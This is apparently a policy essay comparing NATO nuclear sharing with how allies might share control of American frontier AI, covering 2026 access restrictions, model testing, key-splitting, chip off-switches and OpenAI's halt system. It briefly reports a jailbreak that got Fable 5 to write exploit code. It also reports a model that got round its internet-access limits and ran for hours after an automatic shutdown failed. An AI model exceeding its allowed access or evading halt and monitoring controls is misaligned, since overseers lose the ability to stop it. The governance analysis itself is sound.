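Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, and Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to receive either. Nuclear sharing is easier to defend under these rules in peacetime, when American troops guard the bombs and American codes lock them, than in war. In war, the American squadron would hand the bombs to a Belgian or German air force, and the aircraft of a state without nuclear weapons of its own would carry them.

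In the late 1960s, American officials told their allies that nuclear sharing complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty because no weapons would be transferred unless there was a decision to go to war, and the treaty would then no longer bind them. NATO adds that its arrangements existed before the negotiations and that the treaty takes them into account. The negotiating record partly supports this. In 1966 Soviet diplomats made clear that they were not worried about consultation, planning and training within NATO, while the Americans assured them that the United States would never give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The two governments then wrote Articles I and II together, aiming to leave NATO's existing arrangements alone and to meet the Soviet demand that West Germany get no control over nuclear weapons.

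Over the past decade Russia has repeatedly accused the United States and its allies of violating both articles. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, asks whether the Soviet Union or the other signatories ever agreed to every part of the arrangement and, if Moscow tacitly accepted it, why Russia changed its position in the 2010s. The other signatories matter most here because a private understanding between Washington and Moscow may bind those two governments, but other countries agreed to the published text. They can reasonably object that a treaty against transferring nuclear weapons should apply in war, when a transfer would matter most.

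Russia weakened its own accusation in March 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that he would put nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades, and that Russia would do it "without violating our obligations". If Russia's arrangement is lawful, it is hard to see why NATO's is not. Russia has since supplied Belarus with missiles and adapted aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, but as of January 2026 SIPRI had found no conclusive public evidence that the warheads were there.

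The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, claims to have a veto over any use of the weapons on his territory. Kristensen and colleagues answer that Russia is extremely unlikely to let Belarus launch them independently. They are probably right, but a host can have a veto without being able to launch anything. Lukashenko's claim still seems doubtful, because he depends heavily on Moscow and would have to refuse in the middle of a war.

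Britain is a nuclear state, so Article II of the treaty does not apply to it, but Article I still bans the United States from transferring nuclear weapons to it. One MP asked Eagle whether the F-35As were a step towards a fully British weapon, which he thought would raise questions under the treaty. She said they were not.

A host's right to refuse to fly raises few problems under the treaty, because the aircraft belong to the host. A right to forbid the United States to use its bombs would be much harder to reconcile with NATO's description of the United States as having "absolute control and custody" of them.

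### Influence or reassurance?

The best evidence that allies have real influence comes from decisions made long before a war. In the late 1960s American planners were interested in putting atomic demolition munitions, a kind of nuclear mine, in the mountains of eastern Turkey to block a Soviet advance. At a meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group in Ankara, ministers asked NATO's supreme commander for a plan, which Turkey, the United States and NATO's Military Committee would review. Turkish officials seem to have been less enthusiastic than the Americans. The Soviet ambassador in Washington said they had given his government the impression that "they were being pushed by the Americans". Some years later an American official reported that the Turkish position had not changed. The United States never deployed the mines in Turkey.

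The documents do not prove that Turkish reluctance was the reason. West Germany also had doubts about bringing the mines into nuclear sharing, and Washington was unwilling to let commanders decide in advance when to use them. But Turkey had years to hesitate and did not have to confront a president in a crisis. Other allies have kept American weapons off their soil by stating their position in advance. In November 2022, while Finland was applying to join NATO, its president announced that it would not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. Sweden said it did not foresee having any in peacetime. According to SIPRI, both have since signalled that they might accept them in wartime. Polish officials have said they want to host them now.

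Hosts have also debated removing the bombs. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution calling for their removal. In Germany, two of the three parties that formed a government in 2021 had campaigned for removal, but the coalition agreed to keep the bombs. Either country could probably have had them removed if it had insisted, but that would have ended its part in the mission, and with it the special weight that hosts have in consultation.

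Washington has made most of the removals. At the peak in 1971 it had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1991 and 1992 it withdrew all the ground-launched and naval ones, leaving about 700 bombs. There were 480 in 2000 and about 180 around 2007, by which time the Americans had also emptied the vaults at Lakenheath. The number at Incirlik fell from 90 in 2000 to 20 or 30 today. NATO's policy was that further cuts should take account of Russia's larger stock of short-range weapons, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication* notes that the alliance had been willing to make cuts regardless. This history suggests that an ally that values the bombs as a guarantee has little power to keep them, though it doesn't show that the hosts objected.

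NATO calls the arrangements "a visible manifestation of the transatlantic link", which fits the view that sharing is mainly reassurance. The United States has also reassured South Korea without sharing any bombs. When South Koreans began to doubt American protection, President Biden agreed in April 2023 to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group with their government. This gave South Korea more consultation on American nuclear planning, but no veto.

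Both views are partly right. Allies can influence which weapons come to Europe, where they are stored and how NATO plans to use them, because those decisions take years and need the allies' bases, money and aircraft. They have much less influence over whether a US president uses a nuclear weapon on a particular day. This may not trouble them much if the main purpose of nuclear sharing is to reassure them, since most hosts worry more that the United States would fail to defend them than that it would act without asking.

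Recent changes mostly serve that concern. In May 2026 NATO's senior advisers on nuclear policy called consultation a cornerstone of that policy (NATO (2026)). On 18 June the Nuclear Planning Group issued its first ministerial statement since 2007. In it, ministers described the alliance's strategic forces as the supreme guarantee of allied security and promised to modernise NATO's nuclear forces and strengthen its planning (NATO (2026)). A senior official explained that better planning would let allies decide "at the speed of relevance", according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. A faster procedure would make the president more likely to consult the allies at all, but would leave a reluctant government less time to object.

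## What say do allies have over American frontier AI today?

NATO's members have a procedure for discussing American nuclear weapons but none for American frontier AI. In 2026 they were arguing with Washington about whether they could use the best American models at all. In June the American government barred every foreigner from two of them. It relented within three weeks, but by September it was asking American companies to withhold new models from British safety testers until its own testers had finished.

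### A short list of users

The dispute began with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave it to only about fifty organisations, since criminals could use the same skill for attacks. By the end of the month the company wanted to raise the number to 120, and the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. An unnamed official cited the risk of misuse and said Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing service for the federal government. By that second argument, even a completely trustworthy ally is competing with the American government for computing power.

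On 2 June Anthropic announced wider access anyway. Its plans included 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The same day the White House published an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that this preview is voluntary and that a classified threshold determines which models it covers. Allies therefore can't tell whether the US government is examining a particular model before they do.

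### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of approved partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either version, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

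The letter gave no specific reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government's account is not fully convincing either. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told members of Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department makes such assessments. But Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

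Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the release. The order made no exception for the institute, so helping to test the model did not protect Britain's access to it.

### Was it an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners, and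 it is hard to see how the military-intelligence rule justifies cutting off Canadian civilians.

The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that foreigners in the United States count as receiving an export only if someone releases technology to them, and that officials have usually taken this to mean handing over something like source code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, but the essay counters that the rules exempt compiled programs even though a patient engineer can work back from them to the source code.

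An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The legal objections look strong, but they didn't help the allies in the meantime, because Anthropic complied with the letter the day it arrived.

### The allies ask to be "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. The six other members were "quite annoyed and upset", the policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026). The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral, and Canada's Mark Carney said the order showed the danger of depending on particular models (Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*). An official French advisory council described the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch", the long-feared American power to turn off technology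 that Europe relies on, according to Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*

At the opening dinner, allied representatives and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, discussed giving "trusted partners" access despite the restrictions. The Jerusalem Post reported that these partners might be countries or companies. President Emmanuel Macron of France appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment. He expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). But the leaders' joint statement dealt with studying AI's effects on finance and jobs, and RUSI found nothing conclusive in their meeting with the AI companies.

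On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The partners were American organisations, mostly ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while the French government could not.

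### How access came back

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also made several commitments to the American government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, for testing before release
- quick warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
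- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a common security standard for the industry

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). According to DW, he wrote that his department had acted after the company agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The commitments concern Anthropic's security and its cooperation with Washington, and none was made to an ally, so it is hard to tell whether the allies' complaints had any effect. Axios noted that the department could withdraw access again whenever it thought fit.

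Mythos 5 came back more slowly. American organisations got access first, and Anthropic coordinated with the government over access for everyone else. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said the administration was choosing which companies could have the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, published before that month's summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) expected the allies to argue about access in the corridors rather than in the formal sessions.

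The European Union's cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations. By late 2026 ordinary customers could again buy the company's best general model, now *Claude Fable 5.2*, by subscription or through the large American cloud services. Allies' access is much better than it was in June, but it still depends on American permission.

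### Britain's testers

The British institute has tested leading models before release since soon after it was founded in 2023. It has no legal power to demand access to the models and relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

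Two weeks later Stan (2026) reported the explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. An official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies". The security argument has some force, since a model that finds software flaws could find them in American networks. It would justify making the British wait a few weeks, but not excluding them.

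On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A month later the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows why Britain wants early access. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network that followed good security practice and had no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for the newest model. The institute had switched off the safeguards and made an error in setting up the test, so the figures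 don't show what a member of the public could do with the model.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to urge organisations to review their defences. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated its hacking ability "Critical", before the report came out on 1 December. Britain learned from the test how dangerous the model could be, but the test gave it no power to delay the release.

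### What else the allies hold

Allied countries also control much of what American AI companies need. Their holdings differ in what they let an ally do:

| Holding | Where | What it gives an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Mainly the Netherlands and Japan | Leverage, and delay to future chip production |
| Advanced chips and memory | Mainly Taiwan and South Korea | Leverage, and delay to new data centres |
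| Data centres on allied soil | Many countries | Power to stop computing at that site |
| Market rules | European Union | Information, and power to stop sales in Europe |
| Early testing of models | Mainly Britain | Information |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. (Taiwan is a close American partner but not a formal ally.) Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used with those chips. As with uranium in the 1940s, withholding these supplies would hamper the American companies' expansion without stopping the systems they already run.

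A data centre is more like a military base, because the host state can shut it down by cutting the power or sending in the police. But the company can usually run a copy of the model somewhere else, as the United States flew its bombers from Missouri when it couldn't use British bases. Closing a data centre might also hurt the host's own businesses more than it hurts the American government.

European customers have tried to reduce their dependence on American decisions by changing how such sites operate. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) describes an Amazon cloud service run by EU residents and a Microsoft plan to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the company had to stop service. Chavez thinks these measures could slow an American cut-off but not prevent one. They are meant to keep Europe supplied and would not restrict what the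 United States does with its own models.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. According to RUSI, companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can therefore stop sales in a very large market, but it couldn't stop an American agency from using the same model in the United States.

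### Pax Silica

The Trump administration began Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure critical minerals, chips and other inputs for AI from friendly countries. Its founding text is a political declaration, not a treaty. One might expect countries that help supply American AI to be promised access to it in return.

Allies don't seem to have gained a say over American frontier AI by joining Pax Silica. According to Axios, the EU and several European governments joined in late June, while the American order still barred their citizens from Fable 5. Britain was among the first to sign but still lost early access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Members may benefit from American investment and steadier supply chains, but membership did not protect them from either restriction. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Anthropic, told Axios that governments would take part in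 Pax Silica and "build around what we can't" get from the United States.

The United Arab Emirates did better in a separate agreement, in which American officials promised it continued access to American chips as long as it met certain security terms. They called the promise "ironclad". Chavez notes that it isn't law, but thinks the United States would be harmed if it broke such a public promise without a good reason. The Emirates also wanted a say in the rules, which the promise did not provide. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should help to set common controls rather than have "something that gets imposed".

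### The Quebec articles, compared

The 1943 Quebec Agreement between Britain and the United States had separate terms for using the bomb, telling others about it and exchanging information. Allies today have a weak version of the information exchange. British testers may see a new American model early, but no agreement obliges the companies to show it to them.

The allies' biggest loss is their say over which other countries get the technology. Britain could once forbid the United States to pass atomic information to a third country. With frontier AI, only the owner state has that control. The United States can stop Anthropic from serving a British company, but Britain has no power to block Anthropic's sales to a company in the Gulf.

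No known arrangement requires the American government to get an ally's consent before it uses a frontier model, and reformers are not asking for one. Chavez wants Washington to cut off trusted partners only for listed reasons, and normally to give them notice and time to fix the problem first. That would improve considerably on the letter of 12 June by protecting allies' access, but it would give them no say over how the United States itself uses the models.

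The nearest precedent for an allied check comes from banking. In 2006 the New York Times revealed that the US Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, the network banks use to message each other. Allied governments then won changes, including European oversight of each American request. In that case the Americans wanted data that Europeans had, whereas the models and most of the computers for frontier AI are already in American hands.

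The best-known attempt in 2026 to limit how the American government uses a model came from a company, Anthropic, rather than an ally. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". One court blocked that designation in March, but another declined to suspend it in April. According to Fried, the Pentagon feared any supplier that could withdraw its support in a crisis. An ally with a right of consent could do much the same, so the Pentagon would probably object to that too.

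## What would a second key on an AI system consist of?

The second key on a Thor missile could stop a launch because every launch had a single point at which both officers had to act. An AI system has no such point, since a developer trains the model, releases it, and then runs it for months while people use it for many different jobs. A partner state could seek a veto over training, release, a particular use or continued operation, but a device that provides one of these vetoes may not provide the others.

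### An Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan for sharing this kind of control is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan borrows from Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to check.

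Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved it.

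Countries would vote in proportion to their equity:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member.

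Ordinary decisions would take a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could pass them alone. A major decision would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48 percent. To pass one, it would need about 14.7 more percentage points. The other eight founders have 15 percent between them, so the support of all eight would be just enough without anyone else.

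The eight allies could not block a major decision by votes alone, since their 15 percent is far less than a third. They would depend on the rule that six of the nine founders must agree, which lets any four block a decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the four chip suppliers, but no ally could do so alone.

The draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out the rule about founders, and without it the allies might have no veto at all. Companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, or if nobody had bought any of it yet, only 77 percent of the equity would vote, and the American share of the votes would be

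52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

which is just over two-thirds. The United States could then pass major decisions alone. If the 10 percent for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the American share would rise to 52 ÷ 67, or about 78 percent. The omission may be a slip, and it would be easy to correct, but allied negotiators would have to notice it.

The major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. They do not include how a member government uses a model after deployment, although the Quebec Agreement's consent clause covered use of the weapon. The project would promise countries in good standing not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. But enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

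### Six shares out of nine

In addition to votes, Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights, if the technology allows it, and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The plan doesn't specify a method, but a threshold scheme would work. It splits a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it and fewer cannot. The secret here would be the short key that decrypts the weights, since the weights themselves are an enormous file.

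The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose that the secret is 5, and that any two of three governments should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

y = 5 + 3x

Britain receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 8, Canada the value at x = 2, which is 11, and the United States the value at x = 3, which is 14. If Britain and the United States combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Subtracting 3 from Britain's 8 gives the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 5. Britain alone knows only one point, and a line through that point could have any value at x = 0. Real systems use huge numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, which makes every possible secret equally likely to anyone with too few shares.

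Two points fix a line. To require six shares, the scheme uses a curve that takes six points to fix:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here *s* is the secret and the other five numbers are random. Each founder gets one point on the curve.

If *k* of *n* holders must agree, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block them. The choice of rule therefore decides who has a veto:

| Rule | What blocks decryption | American veto | Veto for each ally |
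|---|---|---|---|
| Six of nine founders | Any four refusals | No | No |
| Nine of nine founders | Any one refusal | Yes | Yes |
| The United States and one ally, two of two | Either refusal | Yes | Yes |
| The United States and five of eight allies | An American refusal, or four allied ones | Yes | No |

The nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and 28 of these leave out the United States. Six allies could therefore decrypt the model without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file. They might well have one, because half of the project's computers would be outside the United States. Their ability to decrypt the model would conflict with the voting rules, which let the United States block the release of a model's weights. In a serious quarrel, the allies' shares of the decryption key would probably matter more than the American votes.

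A two-of-two rule is the closest to Thor, but it is fragile. If either government loses its share, neither can use the weights, whereas the founders in a six-of-nine scheme could lose three shares and still use them. The last rule in the table combines the two ideas by giving the United States one half of the key and splitting the other half among the allies. An American government would surely prefer this rule to six of nine.

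How often a veto would work depends heavily on how many allies must refuse. If, for example, each of eight allies independently had a 30 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, a rule that let any one of them block it would stop 94 percent of proposals, while a rule that required four objections would stop only 19 percent. The gap would be smaller if the allies tended to object together.

### After the weights are decrypted

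Splitting a key protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and on ordinary hardware whoever controls that computer can copy them. The founders' agreement to decrypt would then resemble Britain's single consent of July 1945, which covered every later bomb. A government that changed its mind could withdraw its share of the key, but the model would keep running.

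The split also comes only after training, because during training the weights change constantly and the developer's machines must be able to read them. The developer could therefore keep an earlier version. Whoever creates the key could also keep a copy of it, unless the governments generate it jointly. Allies could check that the official copy of the weights was properly locked, but showing that no other copy existed would be much harder.

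Forethought proposes a second safeguard for this reason. The project's data centres would have kill switches accessible to the leaders of all the founding members, meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The plan does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If one could, each ally would have a far stronger veto over continued operation than over decryption, and New Zealand could shut down a project in which the United States had a majority stake. That would strongly protect the allies, but it would also give Washington a good reason to reject the arrangement.

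Half of the switches would also be in American buildings. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block a signal to stop. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. The partner can then stop the chip by not renewing the permission, and the owner gains nothing by blocking the partner's signals.

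### Chips that need permission to keep working

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for chips as temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a certain amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until it gets another. James Petrie proposed an early version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). He wanted to add it through the chip's firmware (its built-in software), ideally within a year and even on chips already sold. This version would only turn chips on or off, not control what they did.

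Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the mechanism into the chip's circuits:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it, probably through its owner, to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't use an old licence again.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops. It also starts from zero whenever someone turns it on.

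Thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, would each do this separately and each control part of the chip's ordinary work. One block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A thief who bypassed one block would still have a chip that made errors in the parts the other blocks control.

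The authority could be one government or several. If each licence needed both an American and a British signature, Britain could stop the chips by declining to sign. A threshold scheme can also split the signing keys, so any of the rules for decrypting weights could apply to licences.

This kind of veto is slow, because a chip can keep working until its allowance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work. If a licence lasts two days and the partner decides to refuse at a random moment, the chips will run for another day on average and two days at worst. At the speed GPT-6.2 Astra showed in the British tests, two days is enough to break into a well-defended network three times. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make an accidental shutdown more likely. The allowance also measures computation rather than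 time, so an owner might save some up by leaving chips idle before a dispute.

The design has not been tested against the owner state, the opponent that matters most here. Petrie mainly wants to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking large numbers of chips. He treats stopping a state that holds the chips, and may have helped design or make them, as a more ambitious problem. A partner state would normally face this harder problem, because the owner state has the chips, the engineers and often the company that designed them.

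Off-switches of this sort would also take years to put in place, because companies need years to design and manufacture new chips, and replacing the old ones takes longer still. Until then, the owner could run its model on chips with no lock.

### Chips that enforce rules

A licence that only turns a chip on or off may be too blunt for a partner to use, because the same chips might also serve hospitals and banks, and shutting them all down to stop one project would do great damage. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to allow narrower refusals. Petrie and colleagues developed the idea in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

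In their design, a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip together with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done and block operations that break a rule. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secrets and may disable itself. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could be given the power to set the rules.

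The guarantee processors could enforce a limit on training by counting the computation used. Each would record how much computation had gone into an intermediate result and send a signed receipt with it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the model, and the processors could block any step that would exceed the limit. They could also require several states to approve a large training run before it started.

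They would also help with decrypted weights. A model could leave one device only in encrypted form, and only other approved devices could decrypt it, with the agreed safeguards in place. The governments would then release their shares of the key to sealed hardware instead of to a company's ordinary computers. The same hardware could give an ally lasting private access to an American model without letting it copy the model or remove the safeguards. That would have met the allies' main complaint of June 2026, though it would give them no veto over what the Americans did with their own copy.

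Petrie and colleagues also suggest a basic set of computations that devices would allow even without a licence. An ally could then stop a new training run while ordinary services continued.

All this depends on both sides trusting the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that states would need to agree on an open design and watch the factories that make it. If two blocs didn't trust each other enough to do that, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, much like a dual key inside every chip, so neither bloc could exploit a secret flaw in its own processor. In Aarne and Petrie's example, including both processors raises the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the total.

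Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, the chance that they would catch at least one of 1,000 compromised devices is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and for 5,000 devices it is over 99 percent. Sampling is therefore good at preventing a large secret training project, which needs many chips. It is almost useless against the theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough. The chance of finding a single bad device this way is one in a thousand.

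Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their system is feasible, but they expect high physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years, and early versions might lack some of both. A chipmaking state could also leave the arrangement gradually by producing chips without guarantee processors. An ally that was watching the factories would get some warning.

### OpenAI's halt system

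A company that runs its own computers can stop a model much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system that connects every job that generates model output on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Ifeng's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the mechanism resembles a chip licence. Monitoring software sends the system the number of a job that should stop. When that job next asks the model for output, the computers check whether it still has permission, and refuse if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the computers briefly store recent permissions. If the system fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request it covers until it works again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, while the company's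 public services have separate arrangements.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or program has decided to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure that aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the company's safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, a model got round its limits on internet access. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). The new system should make that failure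 less likely.

OpenAI could, in principle, give an ally a second key by changing the permission check so that a job needed approval from both the company and, say, the British government. This would be much faster than building new chips. But OpenAI would still run the software and could remove the requirement for British approval. As with Thor, Britain would need its own staff on the sites, or hardware that OpenAI could not alter, before it could rely on such a key. For now, the company alone decides when to use the halt system, and an ally might not even learn of an alert.

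### Which stage each device controls

The devices differ most in which stage of an AI system's life a partner could block:

| Device | Training | Release | A particular use | Continued operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes | Yes, for rival models if the question counts as major | Yes | No | No |
| Split key to the weights | No | Yes | No | No, once decrypted |
| Data-centre kill switch | Yes | No | Only by stopping everything | Yes |
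| Chip licence or embedded off-switch | Yes | No | Only by stopping the chips | Yes, after a delay |
| Guarantee processor | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| OpenAI's halt system | Yes, for the company | No | One research job at a time | Research only |

A particular use is the hardest thing to control, although it was what mattered most with the atomic bomb. A guarantee processor can tell two uses apart only if their computations differ. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model searches a computer system for weaknesses, and the chips do the same work whether the user intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

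A partner could get closer to a veto over use by having reviewers approve particular jobs. The reviewers would need time to read each job and access to what the owner was asking the model to do, which the owner's military and intelligence services would want to keep secret. A few reviewers could check a handful of very large jobs each month, and the chips could be designed to run those only with a partner's signature. But the reviewers could not read millions of ordinary requests a day, and an official who wanted to use a model against political opponents might need only ordinary requests, such as sorting names and drafting messages.

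## Could allies credibly hold a veto over another nation's frontier AI?

Every device for sharing control of an AI system needs an owner state that is willing to install it. The case for an allied veto therefore depends on bargaining power, and on three premises:

1. The owner state needs its allies' chips, money or support.
2. The allies can bargain before the owner's lead in AI becomes decisive.
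3. They can lock in the bargain, so that the owner can't drop it once it no longer needs them.

### A two-stage plan for middle powers

Forethought makes the fullest version of this argument in a plan for middle powers, which is separate from its Intelsat proposal. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that have some influence over AI but no models as good as the best American ones. The plan assumes that American companies will probably be the first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States might then produce as much as 99 percent of the world's output.

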